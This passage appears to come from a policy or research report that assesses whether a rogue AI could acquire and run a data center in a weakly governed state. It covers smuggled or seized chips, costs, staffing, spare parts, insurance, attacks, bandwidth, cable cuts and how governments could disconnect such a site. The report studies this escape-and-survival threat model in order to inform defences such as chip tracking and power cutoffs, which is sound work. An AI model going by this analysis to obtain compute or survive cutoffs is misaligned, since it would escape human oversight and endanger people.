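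Smaller cases are more relevant to a weak state. Epoch AI lists one case of about 10,000 H100e, worth $250 million, and several of between 1,600 and 5,600 H100e. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business over more than $300 million of servers allegedly smuggled to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the prices in the other cases, that is enough to equip a 10 MW site, so a single operation can apparently move enough chips for a site of that size. Only the two largest alleged cases would fill a 100 MW site. A 1 GW site would need more chips than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025.

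The chips in these cases mostly passed through busy trading centers with working governments. *5G CATS* (2026) describes two sets of charges in California that involve shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it added six companies it considers affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

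Enforcement tends to come late. In one of the Californian cases, the alleged exports began in October 2022 and continued until July 2025. *5G CATS* notes that investigators pieced together each diversion months or years later from records. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The blacklisting came 17 months later, although four government departments had wanted it for months.

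Nobody knows what share of diverted chips the authorities stop. Epoch AI guesses that they eventually discover 25%, usually after the chips have gone, and its list leaves out attempts known to have failed. Even in the largest case, it is unclear how much reached China. Prosecutors explicitly trace $510 million of the $2.5 billion of servers there, but other parts of the indictment imply that at least half arrived.

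A rogue AI with a host in Africa or the Middle East could not count on the same success as smugglers supplying China, because a weak state lacks China's many experienced dealers and rich buyers. But a 10 MW site would need only 1.5% of the compute that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved to China, and a 100 MW site would need 15%.

### Chips without a known owner

Some of the chips a rogue AI might use could already be outside anyone's records. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to argue that hidden sites could exist. Epoch AI assigned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to named companies, 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million to "other" owners.

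Epoch AI reached the figure of 3.4 million H100e by estimating total sales and subtracting what it thinks the named owners have. It puts the remainder under "Other", so any error in the total or in a large company's share changes that number. The figure is not a count of missing chips. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners in this category, but many are probably ordinary organizations, such as smaller cloud companies, universities and government laboratories.

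Some of the chips in the "other" category may have been smuggled into China. The ownership data attributes 1.1 million H100e to China, close to the roughly 1.2 million that China appears to have bought legally or made itself. If the 1.1 million excludes smuggled chips, Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would account for about a fifth of the "other" category.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership, and most leading AI developers use chips owned by others. A famous company could own chips in a country with weak courts, and some chips with unknown owners could be in a well-known data center in Frankfurt.

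Because of the gap, current public data could not rule out a rogue site. A 10 MW site would hold 0.3% of the "other" compute and a 100 MW site 3%, both well within the margin of error. The gap is not evidence that such a site exists, or that any of these chips are in a weakly governed state.

### What the hardware costs

In Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, the maker's price works out to about $25,000 per H100e for most of the cases that involved H100s. It works out to $15,000 to $18,000 for the two largest cases, which included many of the newer B200s. Epoch AI reports that gray-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high.

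| Compute | Approximate site size | Normal price | Gray-market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | $15 million to $25 million | $23 million to $50 million |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | $150 million to $250 million | $230 million to $500 million |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion | $2.3 billion to $5 billion |

The figures are rough because the cases differ in how much of the server they include and some values are estimates. But they are consistent with the cost of OpenAI's Abilene site, which is around $31,000 per H100e, including buildings, power and cooling.

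At these prices, a buyer has little reason to choose the older generation, which costs more per H100e and runs far fewer agents. Used H100s might be cheaper than the ones in these cases, but their price would have to fall a long way to make them good value for running a large model. A buyer who settled for them would probably do so because they were easier to get.

A very poor state could not afford many AI servers. Somalia's federal budget was about $1.3 billion in 2025, and much of it came from donors. At normal prices, servers for a 10 MW site would cost 12% to 19% of that budget, and servers for a 100 MW site would cost more than all of it. DR Congo planned to spend around $18 billion in 2025, so servers for the smaller site would cost about 1% of its planned spending and servers for the larger site would cost 8% to 14%.

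A ruler with access to export income might still be able to afford 10 MW. The $335.5 million that Ethiopia's state power company earned from computing sites in its last fiscal year would buy 13,000 to 22,000 H100e at normal prices. But a government that spent its dollars this way would have to explain where they went.

One large company or rich government could pay for chips that the host state could not afford. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in less than three years, enough to equip a 100 MW site at normal prices and possibly at gray-market ones. Even a successful criminal group might be able to pay for the chips for a 10 MW site. For larger sites, the expense makes it more likely that a weak state could host significant compute only if outsiders paid for it.

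### Renting or seizing chips

A rogue AI may be able to rent chips instead of buying them. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). In 2025, an H100 commonly rented for $2 to $3 an hour. At those rates, renting 10,000 of them for a year would cost $175 million to $263 million, about as much as buying them, while renting them for a month would cost $14 million to $22 million.

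Renting chips through a cloud company suits a rogue AI that is getting started or briefly needs more computing power, but it is a poor way to survive a conflict. The company can notice unusual bills, respond to a police request and cut off the customer within minutes. An AI that can rent chips can also rent them in Virginia or Singapore, where there are far more. Renting them in a weakly governed state is useful only if foreign governments have no power over the cloud company, or if local officials prevent it from ending the contract.

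Seizure would give the host more control. Governments have seized computing equipment before, as Paraguay did with illegal cryptocurrency miners' machines. An armed group could also seize a data center. The new holder would pay nothing for the chips and would not need a license to import them.

A weakly governed state could seize only the AI chips already on its territory, and few such states have many. The owner would also know immediately that the chips had been taken and where they had been. Foreign suppliers could withhold software updates and spare parts, and the owner's government might bomb the building rather than leave it under hostile control. To keep the site running, the state would need the cooperation of the existing staff or of other technicians who knew the system.

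Seizure is most plausible after outsiders have built a large site in a country whose government then collapses or changes sides. The chips would have arrived lawfully, and every check would have happened before the danger existed. Export rules also apply to later changes of use, but they have little effect on a militia that already has the machines. This risk grows as companies build more large sites in unstable places, even without any smuggling.

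### Whether weak customs help

In the diversion cases, chips passed through Singapore and Malaysia, where customs services work far better than in Somalia. The cases therefore give little support to the idea that chips flow to places where customs officers take bribes or don't inspect shipments. Smugglers apparently valued busy trade, established data centers and ordinary commercial relationships more than a weak border.

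Import checks matter less than export controls. The seller is mainly responsible for getting a license, and production depends on a few companies that governments can regulate. A country that wants AI chips has little reason to stop them at its own border. If TSMC's customers refused to supply a buyer, corrupt officials in Mogadishu could not provide the chips instead.

Weak government is more helpful for evading export controls once the chips have arrived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can verify after the sale who is using the chips and whether they have moved to another country. The controls provide no way to do this. A weakly governed state may offer none of the help available in a well-run country, where inspectors can visit a site, courts can order a company to open its books, and prosecutors can share evidence with Washington.

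Sellers would also find it much harder to check on their chips in person in a country where their staff might be kidnapped, or where the army guards the site and refuses them entry. Nvidia counted the servers at Megaspeed's sites and, according to Epoch AI, sent staff to inspect the installation of one $120 million order. Such visits don't always prevent diversion.

On the other hand, a weakly governed state attracts more suspicion. An extra $200 million of servers could go unnoticed in Malaysia, which imports billions of dollars' worth. The same order from a country that has never bought an AI server would stand out in the exporter's records, even if local customs kept none. Many sellers, banks and insurers would refuse the business or ask for proof that the customer is real.

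Tracking chips directly would make the host's customs service less important. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and argue that this could work however few chips a dangerous AI needs. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether companies and governments would accept the tracking. By December 2025, Nvidia had developed a way to verify a chip's location, and in March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported chips.

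Such a system would work best for new chips. If it began in 2027, about 50 million H100e would already have been sold, many of them in older chips without the necessary security features. Governments would have to find and register those older chips in their current locations, and a weakly governed host state could do little to help.

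## Builders, operators, spare parts and money

Once the chips arrive, people have to wire the building, fill the cooling pipes and replace broken parts, and someone has to pay for it all.

### Who builds a data center, and how long it takes

Most of the builders work in ordinary construction trades. Electricians install the transformers and cables, and pipefitters connect the cooling system. Controls engineers then program the equipment that starts pumps and generators in the right order. Network engineers link the racks, and cluster engineers set up the software that lets thousands of chips work on one job.

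*The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People* (YazdanPanah, 2026) models the construction of a 64 MW site in the American Midwest. The work would take 1.1 million hours over 20 months, with an average of 317 workers and a peak of about 750. The region would have enough workers for the average, but the peak would heavily strain its supply of electricians, pipefitters and several other trades. The model's peak is about 12 workers per megawatt, far above the 0.7 to 2 in a study the paper cites. Abilene, with about 3,000 people on a campus of roughly a gigawatt, falls between them at about 3 per megawatt.

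Far fewer people run a site than build it. Lightcast, a labor market research firm, puts permanent staff at 50 to 400, and Brookings gives dozens to a few hundred for large projects. Oracle (2026), which has an interest in promising jobs, says its AI sites typically employ more than a thousand.

| Site | Construction workers at the peak | Permanent staff | Build time in compute hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
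| 10 MW | About 200 | 25 to 50 | About a year |
| 100 MW | About 1,000 | 50 to 200 | About two years to first operation |
| 1 GW | 3,000 to 10,000 | 200 to over 1,000 | One to two years for the first buildings, longer for the rest |

The 10 MW row is the least certain. Its construction figure comes from scaling YazdanPanah's model down to an assumed one-year project. The staff figure is based on having two technicians and three guards on duty at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so the total is about 25. About ten would be technicians, few enough to bring in from abroad.

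Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes about another year. Abilene's first 147 MW took 13 months.

Much less evidence comes from poorer countries. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai, but that figure counts from the land purchase and so includes planning time that the other figures leave out. Johor's rapid growth shows that a middle-income country can build much faster. A country with few builders would probably be slower than either the United States or Malaysia, and waiting for equipment could delay it further. Even North American buyers wait more than two years on average for a large transformer.

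### How often the hardware fails

When a site has thousands of the same part, failures become a daily problem even if each part rarely fails. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first link failure within half an hour, even if each link between a server and a network switch lasted five years on average.

Faulty chips caused 148 of the 419 interruptions in Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, and faults in the chips' memory caused 72, according to Lockwood. Meta has since become better at isolating bad chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run on about 32,000 chips, in which processor faults caused only 7% of interruptions and memory was the leading cause at 23%.

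Two records cover newer chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 GB300s. Dividing the failures by the number of chips and days gives comparable weekly rates:

| Cluster | Failures recorded | Per week with 1,000 chips | Per week with 10,000 chips |
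|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 419 in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips | 3.3 | 33 |
| Meta, later run | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 2.0 | 20 |
| Lablup, B200 | 17 in 55 days on 504 chips | 4.3 | 43 |
| Reflection AI, GB300 | 99 in four weeks on 10,500 chips | 2.4 | 24 |

The rate for Meta's later run assumes eight chips per server. Lablup's rate is based on so few failures that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.5 to 7. Reflection AI kept its log to study recovery rather than failure rates, so its count may be incomplete. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* advertises 56.6 hours of stable operation on 3,000 chips, or about one failure a week per 1,000 chips, but a cloud company naturally publicizes its best results.

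A 10 MW site with 4,320 new chips would therefore probably have 9 to 19 failures a week, or one every 9 to 20 hours. Google DeepMind's simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, which implies a much higher rate of one failure every two hours.

### Why agents cope better than a training run

A single failed chip stops an ordinary training job until the operator finds the fault, brings in a spare and reloads the last saved version of the model. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Meta raised that share to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that can restart separately.

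If a rack fails at a 10 MW site running agents, about 3,500 of the 210,000 copies stop and the rest keep working. About 80% of the hardware in Reflection AI's run did inference, and when part of it failed, software moved the work to healthy machines while training continued. Only 16% of failures were in the training hardware, but each one restarted the whole training job.

The operator's skill matters more for training. At Lablup's failure rate, a training job on 4,320 chips would stop about every nine hours. Lablup's median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries, so the job would lose roughly 17% of its time. When staff restarted the job by hand, the median was 3.3 hours, which would raise the loss to roughly 27%. Meta lost only 3% to 5% on a job more than seven times as large. It had built a tool that checks tens of thousands of chips in seconds and, in tests, identified the faulty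 server 98% of the time.

A shortage of spare parts would limit a site that had lost its suppliers. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the manufacturer. If those are shares of servers, and no failed server returned, a site would lose 11% to 26% of its capacity in six months and 22% to 46% in a year. Technicians could slow the decline by taking working parts from broken servers. An isolated site could therefore run agents through a conflict lasting months, though fewer of them over time.

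A single failure in the power equipment, however, can shut down a whole site. Reflection AI had several power problems that made its entire fleet unusable. A site that lost its only large transformer might wait years for another.

### Ways around a shortage of skilled people

Factories can do much of the assembly. Nvidia's newest systems arrive as complete racks, and suppliers sell power and cooling equipment in prefabricated modules. Crusoe's containers at oil wells show that computing equipment can work at sites with hardly any permanent buildings, though those containers held Bitcoin machines, which are much simpler than AI servers. Factory assembly doesn't guarantee reliability. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that the internal wiring of early GB200 racks remained unreliable even after extensive testing, and that operators lacked good tools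 to find the faults. Reflection AI's run on the GB300 suggests that the technology has matured since then, but operators still need people who can repair it.

Foreign contractors are the most proven solution to a shortage of local engineers. They already build mines, ports and power stations in countries with that shortage, and foreigners own most of Ethiopia's Bitcoin mines. But contractors are hard to keep when fighting starts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some data center developers in the Middle East relaxed their rules on in-person work because of the war with Iran, and that salaries there may have to include hazard pay.

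A fenced zone with its own guards, power and housing can protect foreign workers from crime and minor unrest, but it gives less protection against an insurgency. In Mozambique, the French company TotalEnergies was building a $20 billion gas project inside a guarded zone when insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma in March 2021. The company withdrew its staff, and construction stopped for more than four years.

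Remote management works well for software. In Reflection AI's run, 89 of the 99 recorded failures needed no human intervention, and two engineers at a time were on call for the rest. But the company rented its machines from providers whose own staff handled repairs. Some faults also need several kinds of expert. Lablup's cluster had a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, and engineers from five organizations, including Nvidia, diagnosed it jointly. A site that Nvidia refused to support would lack that help.

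An AI could fill part of this gap by diagnosing faults and directing unskilled people through the repairs. Some repairs are simple. In *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), a study of network cards at a large data center operator, taking out a card and putting it back solved the problem in 39% to 63% of the cases where technicians tried it, depending on the card. A person with no training could do that by following instructions on a phone. Work on high-voltage wiring or leaking coolant pipes is much riskier, because a beginner's mistake could kill someone or destroy a rack worth $3 million. There seems to be no published test of AI directing untrained workers through the construction or repair of a data center, so this is the most speculative of the five solutions.

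### Lenders and insurers

A rich backer could pay cash for a 10 MW site, which costs roughly $300 million, but a 100 MW site costs ten times as much and would usually need loans or government money.

Lenders want assurance that they will be repaid, which is why Microsoft wanted a payment guarantee from Kenya. They would also find it hard to recover anything if a borrower in a weakly governed state defaulted. About 80% of the cost of a data center is IT equipment, which companies replace every three to six years, according to Bank of America figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. A bank in Texas can ask a court to let it seize the servers while they still have value, but in a country whose courts have little power, the bank might never gain access to them.

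Insurance can reassure lenders, but its price rises sharply in a war. Hoffman (2026) reports in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* that $100 million of war and terrorism cover cost $250,000 a year before the fighting with Iran and $5 million in April 2026. At the wartime rate, cover for a 10 MW site would cost $15 million a year, about two-thirds of the cost of running the site entirely on diesel. Cover for a 100 MW site would cost $150 million a year, if insurers were willing to provide that much. Ordinary property insurance may not help, since many policies exclude war damage. Hart Energy (2026) reports that legal battles over who pays for damaged Gulf energy sites began within weeks of the strikes.

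A rogue AI with its own money could do without lenders and insurers, but it would then bear the whole loss if anything happened to the site.

### Theft, seizure and attack

The equipment is an obvious target for thieves. Patel and Nishball put the price of a server with eight H100s at about $190,000 in 2025, which is probably more than a guard in a very poor country would earn in a lifetime. Brookings notes that H100s and H200s are small enough to smuggle, while some specialized AI hardware is much harder to steal. Stolen chips would also have eager buyers in China's gray market. An owner could pay the guards more, but would still depend on their loyalty.

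Governments can take more than thieves can. A government has to offer a foreign company good terms to attract it, but after the company builds, it can't easily leave, so the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the profits. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. AI hardware loses value quickly and needs outside support, so a government gains less by seizing it than by seizing a copper mine. This gives the owner some protection, but only if the government is thinking years ahead. In Venezuela, for example, the authorities who raided Bernardo Medina's Bitcoin mines took everything in a day.

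Armed attack can do lasting damage to data centers, even those run by a very capable operator in a rich country. Six months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Water from the fire-suppression systems had added to the damage. Operators can use reinforced buildings, underground halls and air defenses, but Brookings warns that these are costly and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

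An attacker can also hit the data center's power supply instead. Iran struck energy infrastructure in at least six Gulf states, according to Hart Energy. Armed groups in much poorer countries can do this too. In January 2025, a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war hit the power station at the Merowe dam with drones, causing blackouts across much of the north.

### Whether weak government attracts data centers

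Weak government could be an attraction because it means fewer permits, fewer inspections and officials who will speed things up for a fee. Speed is valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100 MW site in the United States about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. That is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled.

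But the risks can easily outweigh a year's head start. Insurance at the Gulf's wartime rate would use up the $550 million gain in less than four years. For an uninsured owner, a 5.5% chance of losing the site soon after it opened would cancel the gain. At the Gulf's prewar rate, insurance would cost only $7.5 million a year, so whether the head start is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the country is. Even in a fairly safe country, the owner gains only if the site actually opens sooner, and a project that skips permits still needs a substation and electricians.

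Investors have reacted to danger even in the Gulf, where governments are rich and well organized. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (MSN, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its planned site in the UAE. Bitcoin miners have set up in countries with much weaker governments, but an AI company would have far more to lose from a raid there. A new AI site costs about 750 times as much per megawatt as BitFuFu's aging machines in Ethiopia are worth. An AI company using old, cheap chips would risk a loss closer to the miners'.

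A rogue AI would not need to earn a normal return, so it might accept risks that no company would. It would still need someone to keep out thieves and rival armed groups. A commander who firmly controls one district could do that even if the national government could not, but he or she could also keep raising the price of protection or sell the machines to a higher bidder.

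## Internet connections: cables, satellites and shutdowns

An armed commander can guard a data center, but the center's internet connection may run for thousands of kilometers through other countries and under the sea. A rogue AI would need that connection for most of its activity abroad, so it matters how much capacity the site would need and who could cut the connection.

### How much capacity a site would need

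Text needs very little bandwidth. A token averages about 4 bytes, so an agent that writes 35 tokens per second produces about 1,100 bits per second. A 10 MW site with new chips could run at most about 700,000 agents, which would together send 0.8 Gbit/s. If they read eight tokens for every one they wrote, they would receive about 6 Gbit/s.

A more typical load of 210,000 agents with longer contexts gives nearly the same result. Together, the agents would output 0.24 Gbit/s. The coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded imply at most about 20 new input tokens per output token, so traffic for the whole site would be at most about 5 Gbit/s.

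These figures are too high for agents that work mainly on files stored at the site, which never leave the building, and too low for agents that browse the web as people do. A typical web page, with its images and scripts, is around 2.5 megabytes. If 210,000 agents each opened one page a minute, the site would need 70 Gbit/s, though agents that fetched only the text would need far less.

A site rarely has to move model files. A trillion-parameter model that takes up 500 gigabytes can be sent in 67 minutes at 1 Gbit/s or 11 hours at 100 Mbit/s. It also fits on an ordinary portable drive, so a slow link would not keep a model out of a country. Low-communication training with other sites would add about 0.35 Gbit/s of traffic for a model with 100 billion parameters and 3.5 Gbit/s for one with a trillion.

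Africa Bandwidth Maps (2026), which tracks the continent's fiber networks, collects regulators' figures for each country's international capacity. The table compares some of these figures with what a site would need, assuming 6 Gbit/s for a 10 MW site and scaling up for larger ones. The Ethiopian figure comes from the state operator, Ethio telecom.

| Country | International capacity | Share for 10 MW | Share for 100 MW | Share for 1 GW |
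|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eswatini (2024) | 67 Gbit/s | 9% | 90% | 9 times the total |
| Seychelles (2024) | 152 Gbit/s | 4% | 40% | 4 times the total |
| Niger (2024) | 200 Gbit/s | 3% | 30% | 3 times the total |
| Tanzania (2025) | 2,863 Gbit/s | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |
| Ethiopia (2025/26) | 3,000 Gbit/s | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |

Niger, where jihadist groups operate across much of the west, is the clearest case of a weakly governed state here. A 10 MW site would be harder to connect there than the national total suggests, because five operators share the capacity. Airtel has 140 Gbit/s, but the smallest operator has only 2.8 Gbit/s, less than half of what the site would need. The site would be a very large customer for any operator except Airtel. Ethiopia's total is also somewhat inflated, because it includes at least 500 Gbit/s of caching (copies of popular content stored inside the country), which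 would not help agents reach systems abroad.

Most of these figures show the capacity operators have paid to switch on, and the cables can often carry much more. Tanzania had activated only 16% of the capacity available to it. Meta and its partners finished 2Africa, a cable around the continent, in November 2025. Each fiber pair on its western part can carry 21,000 Gbit/s, 35 times what a 1 GW site would use. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that Africa's capacity has grown 35% a year since 2022, faster than any other region's. In December 2007, the whole continent had 67 Gbit/s, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps, about as much as Eswatini has now.

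A 10 MW site could get enough bandwidth almost anywhere that has fiber. A 100 MW site would need a well-connected coast or a new contract with a neighboring country's operators. Even with a 1 GW site, a weak state would probably run out of electricity before bandwidth.

### Cables, landing stations and land links

Submarine cables reportedly carry more than 99% of the internet traffic between continents. Each contains several pairs of glass fibers and comes ashore at a landing station, where equipment passes the signals to fiber on land. Landlocked countries buy capacity from neighbors that have landing stations.

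| Country | Links to the rest of the world |
|---|---|
| Guinea | One submarine cable, with a second planned |
| Mauritania | Two submarine cables, the second landed in May 2026 |
| Tanzania | Four submarine cables |
| Côte d'Ivoire | At least five submarine cables |
| Djibouti | More than 13 submarine cables |
| Ethiopia (landlocked) | Land links, with Djibouti as an important gateway |
| Niger (landlocked) | New fiber to the borders of five neighbors |
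| South Sudan (landlocked) | First fiber link runs through Uganda to cables at Mombasa, Kenya |

Africa Bandwidth Maps reports that before South Sudan had that link, it relied on satellites and a chain of microwave towers to Uganda. Land links have since become common. In sub-Saharan Africa and its neighbors, traffic crossing land borders to reach a submarine cable grew 45% in 2023, to 3,033 Gbit/s, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps' *Africa Telecom Transmission Network Map 2024* (2024).

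Good connections can reach places that a national government doesn't control. M23 rebels captured Goma, in eastern DR Congo, in January 2025. In February 2026, the telecom company Paratus announced a 2,000 km fiber route between Goma and Mombasa through Rwanda, Uganda and Kenya. A site in Goma could have a good connection without the Congolese government's help, but it would depend on three other governments.

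Satellite connections carry less data than cables but don't cross a neighbor's territory. A standard terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, downloads at roughly 100 to 200 Mbit/s. A handful of terminals could carry the text traffic of a 1 MW site, while a 10 MW site would need dozens. Larger satellite links also exist. In *SES's And Gilat Telecom's Resilient Network Restores Connectivity In Africa*, a 2020 company statement published by Scoop, the two satellite firms said they had reconnected customers in DR Congo within four days of a cable cut.

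### How often cables fail

Ships' anchors, storms and undersea landslides regularly break cables. Gulf News' *Red Sea cable cuts* reports 150 to 200 faults worldwide a year and says that only a handful of companies can repair them.

One event can break several cables, which limits the protection that extra cables provide. In March 2024, four cables failed together off Côte d'Ivoire, while three others nearby kept working. TeleGeography's *Network Infrastructure Trends in Africa* (2024) notes that many West African countries had only one cable, ACE, which was among the four. Those countries lost their entire submarine connection.

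In September 2025, at least three cables failed in the Red Sea near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Connections slowed in countries including India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Experts told AP that a ship was the likely cause (*Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access*, 2025). Most traffic still got through because internet companies usually have several routes and switch to another when one fails (Fortune, 2025).

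Cable repairs in the Red Sea have taken from three weeks to four months, according to a list of faults from Gulf News. Politics can matter more than engineering, because whoever controls the water can decide when a repair ship may enter. In February 2024, a ship hit by Houthi missiles probably dragged its anchor across three cables near Yemen. Heise's *AAE-1* reports that one of them was repaired after tough negotiations in the conflict area.

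Cable failures continued in 2026. In January, a fault on the West Africa Cable System (WACS) disrupted service in DR Congo, which sends much of its traffic over that cable (African Wireless Communications' *DRC faces telecom disruptions linked to West Africa Cable System outage* (2026)). After repeated WACS failures in the neighboring Republic of Congo, the operator MTN connected to the 2Africa cable in February as a second route (MEA Tech Watch's *MTN Congo taps 2Africa cable to strengthen network resilience* (2026)). Damage to a cable between Syria and Egypt severely disrupted service across Syria, whose state operator blamed sabotage (Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*).

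A cloud company would lose its foreign customers during a three-week outage. The outage would be less serious for a rogue AI, as long as its agents had useful work to do at the site or a satellite link for the most urgent messages.

### Government shutdowns

Governments also cut connections on purpose. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns. Myanmar had 95 shutdowns and India had 65. All of Africa had 30, according to Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026).

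The total number of internet shutdowns overstates the risk to a data center. It includes 94 blocks on social media and messaging platforms, such as the TikTok suspensions that put the United States and Albania on the list. Many other shutdowns affect a single town or district.

National shutdowns do happen, though. Tanzania cut off the internet on October 29, 2025, when protests broke out during its presidential election. Cloudflare, an American company that handles a large share of web traffic, saw Tanzanian traffic fall by more than 90%. Traffic began to return after about 26 hours, but Rosson and Anthonio put the whole shutdown at five days. The government's order also covered satellite internet. In the Republic of Congo, traffic was near zero for about 60 hours during the 2026 presidential election, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Q1 2026 Internet Disruptions Report*.

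Iran's shutdowns lasted much longer. The government cut almost all traffic for most of January 2026 in response to mass protests, then did so again when the United States and Israel attacked. Ohlsen reports in *Natural disasters and government interference* that the country reconnected in the second quarter after 88 days. Some users stayed online throughout. IT Brief Australia describes "whitelists" of approved websites and "white SIM cards" for selected people. The government could make these exceptions because it filtered traffic instead of disconnecting the country's networks.

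A government that wanted to protect a data center could exempt it in the same way. A country's record of shutdowns is therefore weak evidence of whether a favored site would lose its connection. But Iran's government is far more capable than Somalia's, and a weaker government might only be able to order operators to shut off all connections.

### Who could cut off a rogue site

The host government is the most obvious party to cut a site's connection, and even quite weak governments have shut down internet service. In May 2025, while rival armed groups were fighting in Tripoli, Libya's government got six major carriers to shut down the internet there. Authorities in DR Congo cut service in Goma on January 23, 2025, days before they lost the city. As with electricity, disconnecting a town takes much less control than policing it. But if the site's owner had bribed the officials in charge, they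 would have no reason to order a shutdown.

A neighboring country may be able to disrupt a state's internet connection instead. On October 23, 2025, a partial outage in Cameroon lasted 17 hours. It also disrupted service for 15 hours in the landlocked Central African Republic, which gets its internet through Cameroon. Operators blamed a fault at a landing station, but Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering because service returned so quickly. The Internet Society (2026) says deliberate disruptions are becoming harder to distinguish from accidental ones.

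Cable owners could refuse to carry a site's traffic, but they might struggle to agree. The 2Africa cable's owners include companies from the United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Local companies also run some landing stations. Guinea's second cable will land at a station that a Guinean company will manage for 25 years.

The closest real case to a rogue site is a set of criminal compounds in Myanmar, near the Thai border, where gangs run online scams in territory the national government barely controls. In 2025, Thailand twice ordered cuts to internet service, phone lines and electricity across the border. The compounds switched to Starlink and their own generators, and sold power to local residents at a large markup. In October 2025, about eight months after the first Thai cuts, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centers.

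This case suggests that a cutoff by one country is not enough to stop a site that has prepared for it, and that a satellite operator can be very effective once it decides to act. A 10 MW site would be harder to keep running than a scam compound because it would need almost two tankers of diesel a day and much more bandwidth than a few satellite terminals could provide.

Governments can also stop satellite internet on the ground. Rosson and Anthonio found 14 such shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before. The methods included confiscating equipment, arresting owners and demanding new permit fees. All of these require someone to reach the terminals, which a well-armed site could prevent.

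### What disconnection would cost

A cooperating operator can disconnect one customer and leave everyone else online. Without that cooperation, a foreign government might have to cut off a whole town or country. In Niger, that would mean disconnecting the entire population to stop a 10 MW site that uses about 3% of the capacity.

People in poor or violent places can depend heavily on an internet connection. A UN official said the shutdown in Goma had severely hindered the humanitarian response. In Chad, Starlink was the only internet service at two refugee camps, and a three-day cutoff over permit fees disrupted aid. An activist in Myanmar told Access Now that without the internet, villagers have to send someone by motorbike to get medical help. Foreign governments might accept such harm for a few days in an emergency, but a cutoff lasting months would be much harder to justify, especially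 if the site could keep running anyway.

The most detailed study of disconnection as a response to rogue AI is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). It considers a much bigger action, shutting down the whole internet to stop an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer doubts the United States could do this, because the internet has no central switch and its traffic can take many routes, including private cables and satellites. Most of the largest network companies are probably outside the United States, and a shutdown would do enormous harm to finance, public safety and other essential services.

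Those objections are weaker for a single site at a known location in a country with one or two cables. But Vermeer's point that even a successful internet shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI still applies, so someone would still have to destroy it by other means. Vermeer mentions cutting the power to a data center as a more local option. Where possible, this is better in almost every way, because it stops the computers as well as isolating them.

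### What a cut-off site could still do

A site without an international link could still use its chips. AI agents could search for flaws in software already stored there, design weapons or plan attacks. The AI could keep improving its own model through reinforcement learning. It could also help its protectors with local surveillance or drones.

Internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic directly to one another, can keep parts of the internet working inside a country when its foreign links fail. DR Congo has four, according to the Internet Society's *Democratic Republic of the Congo*, so some domestic connections might survive there too.

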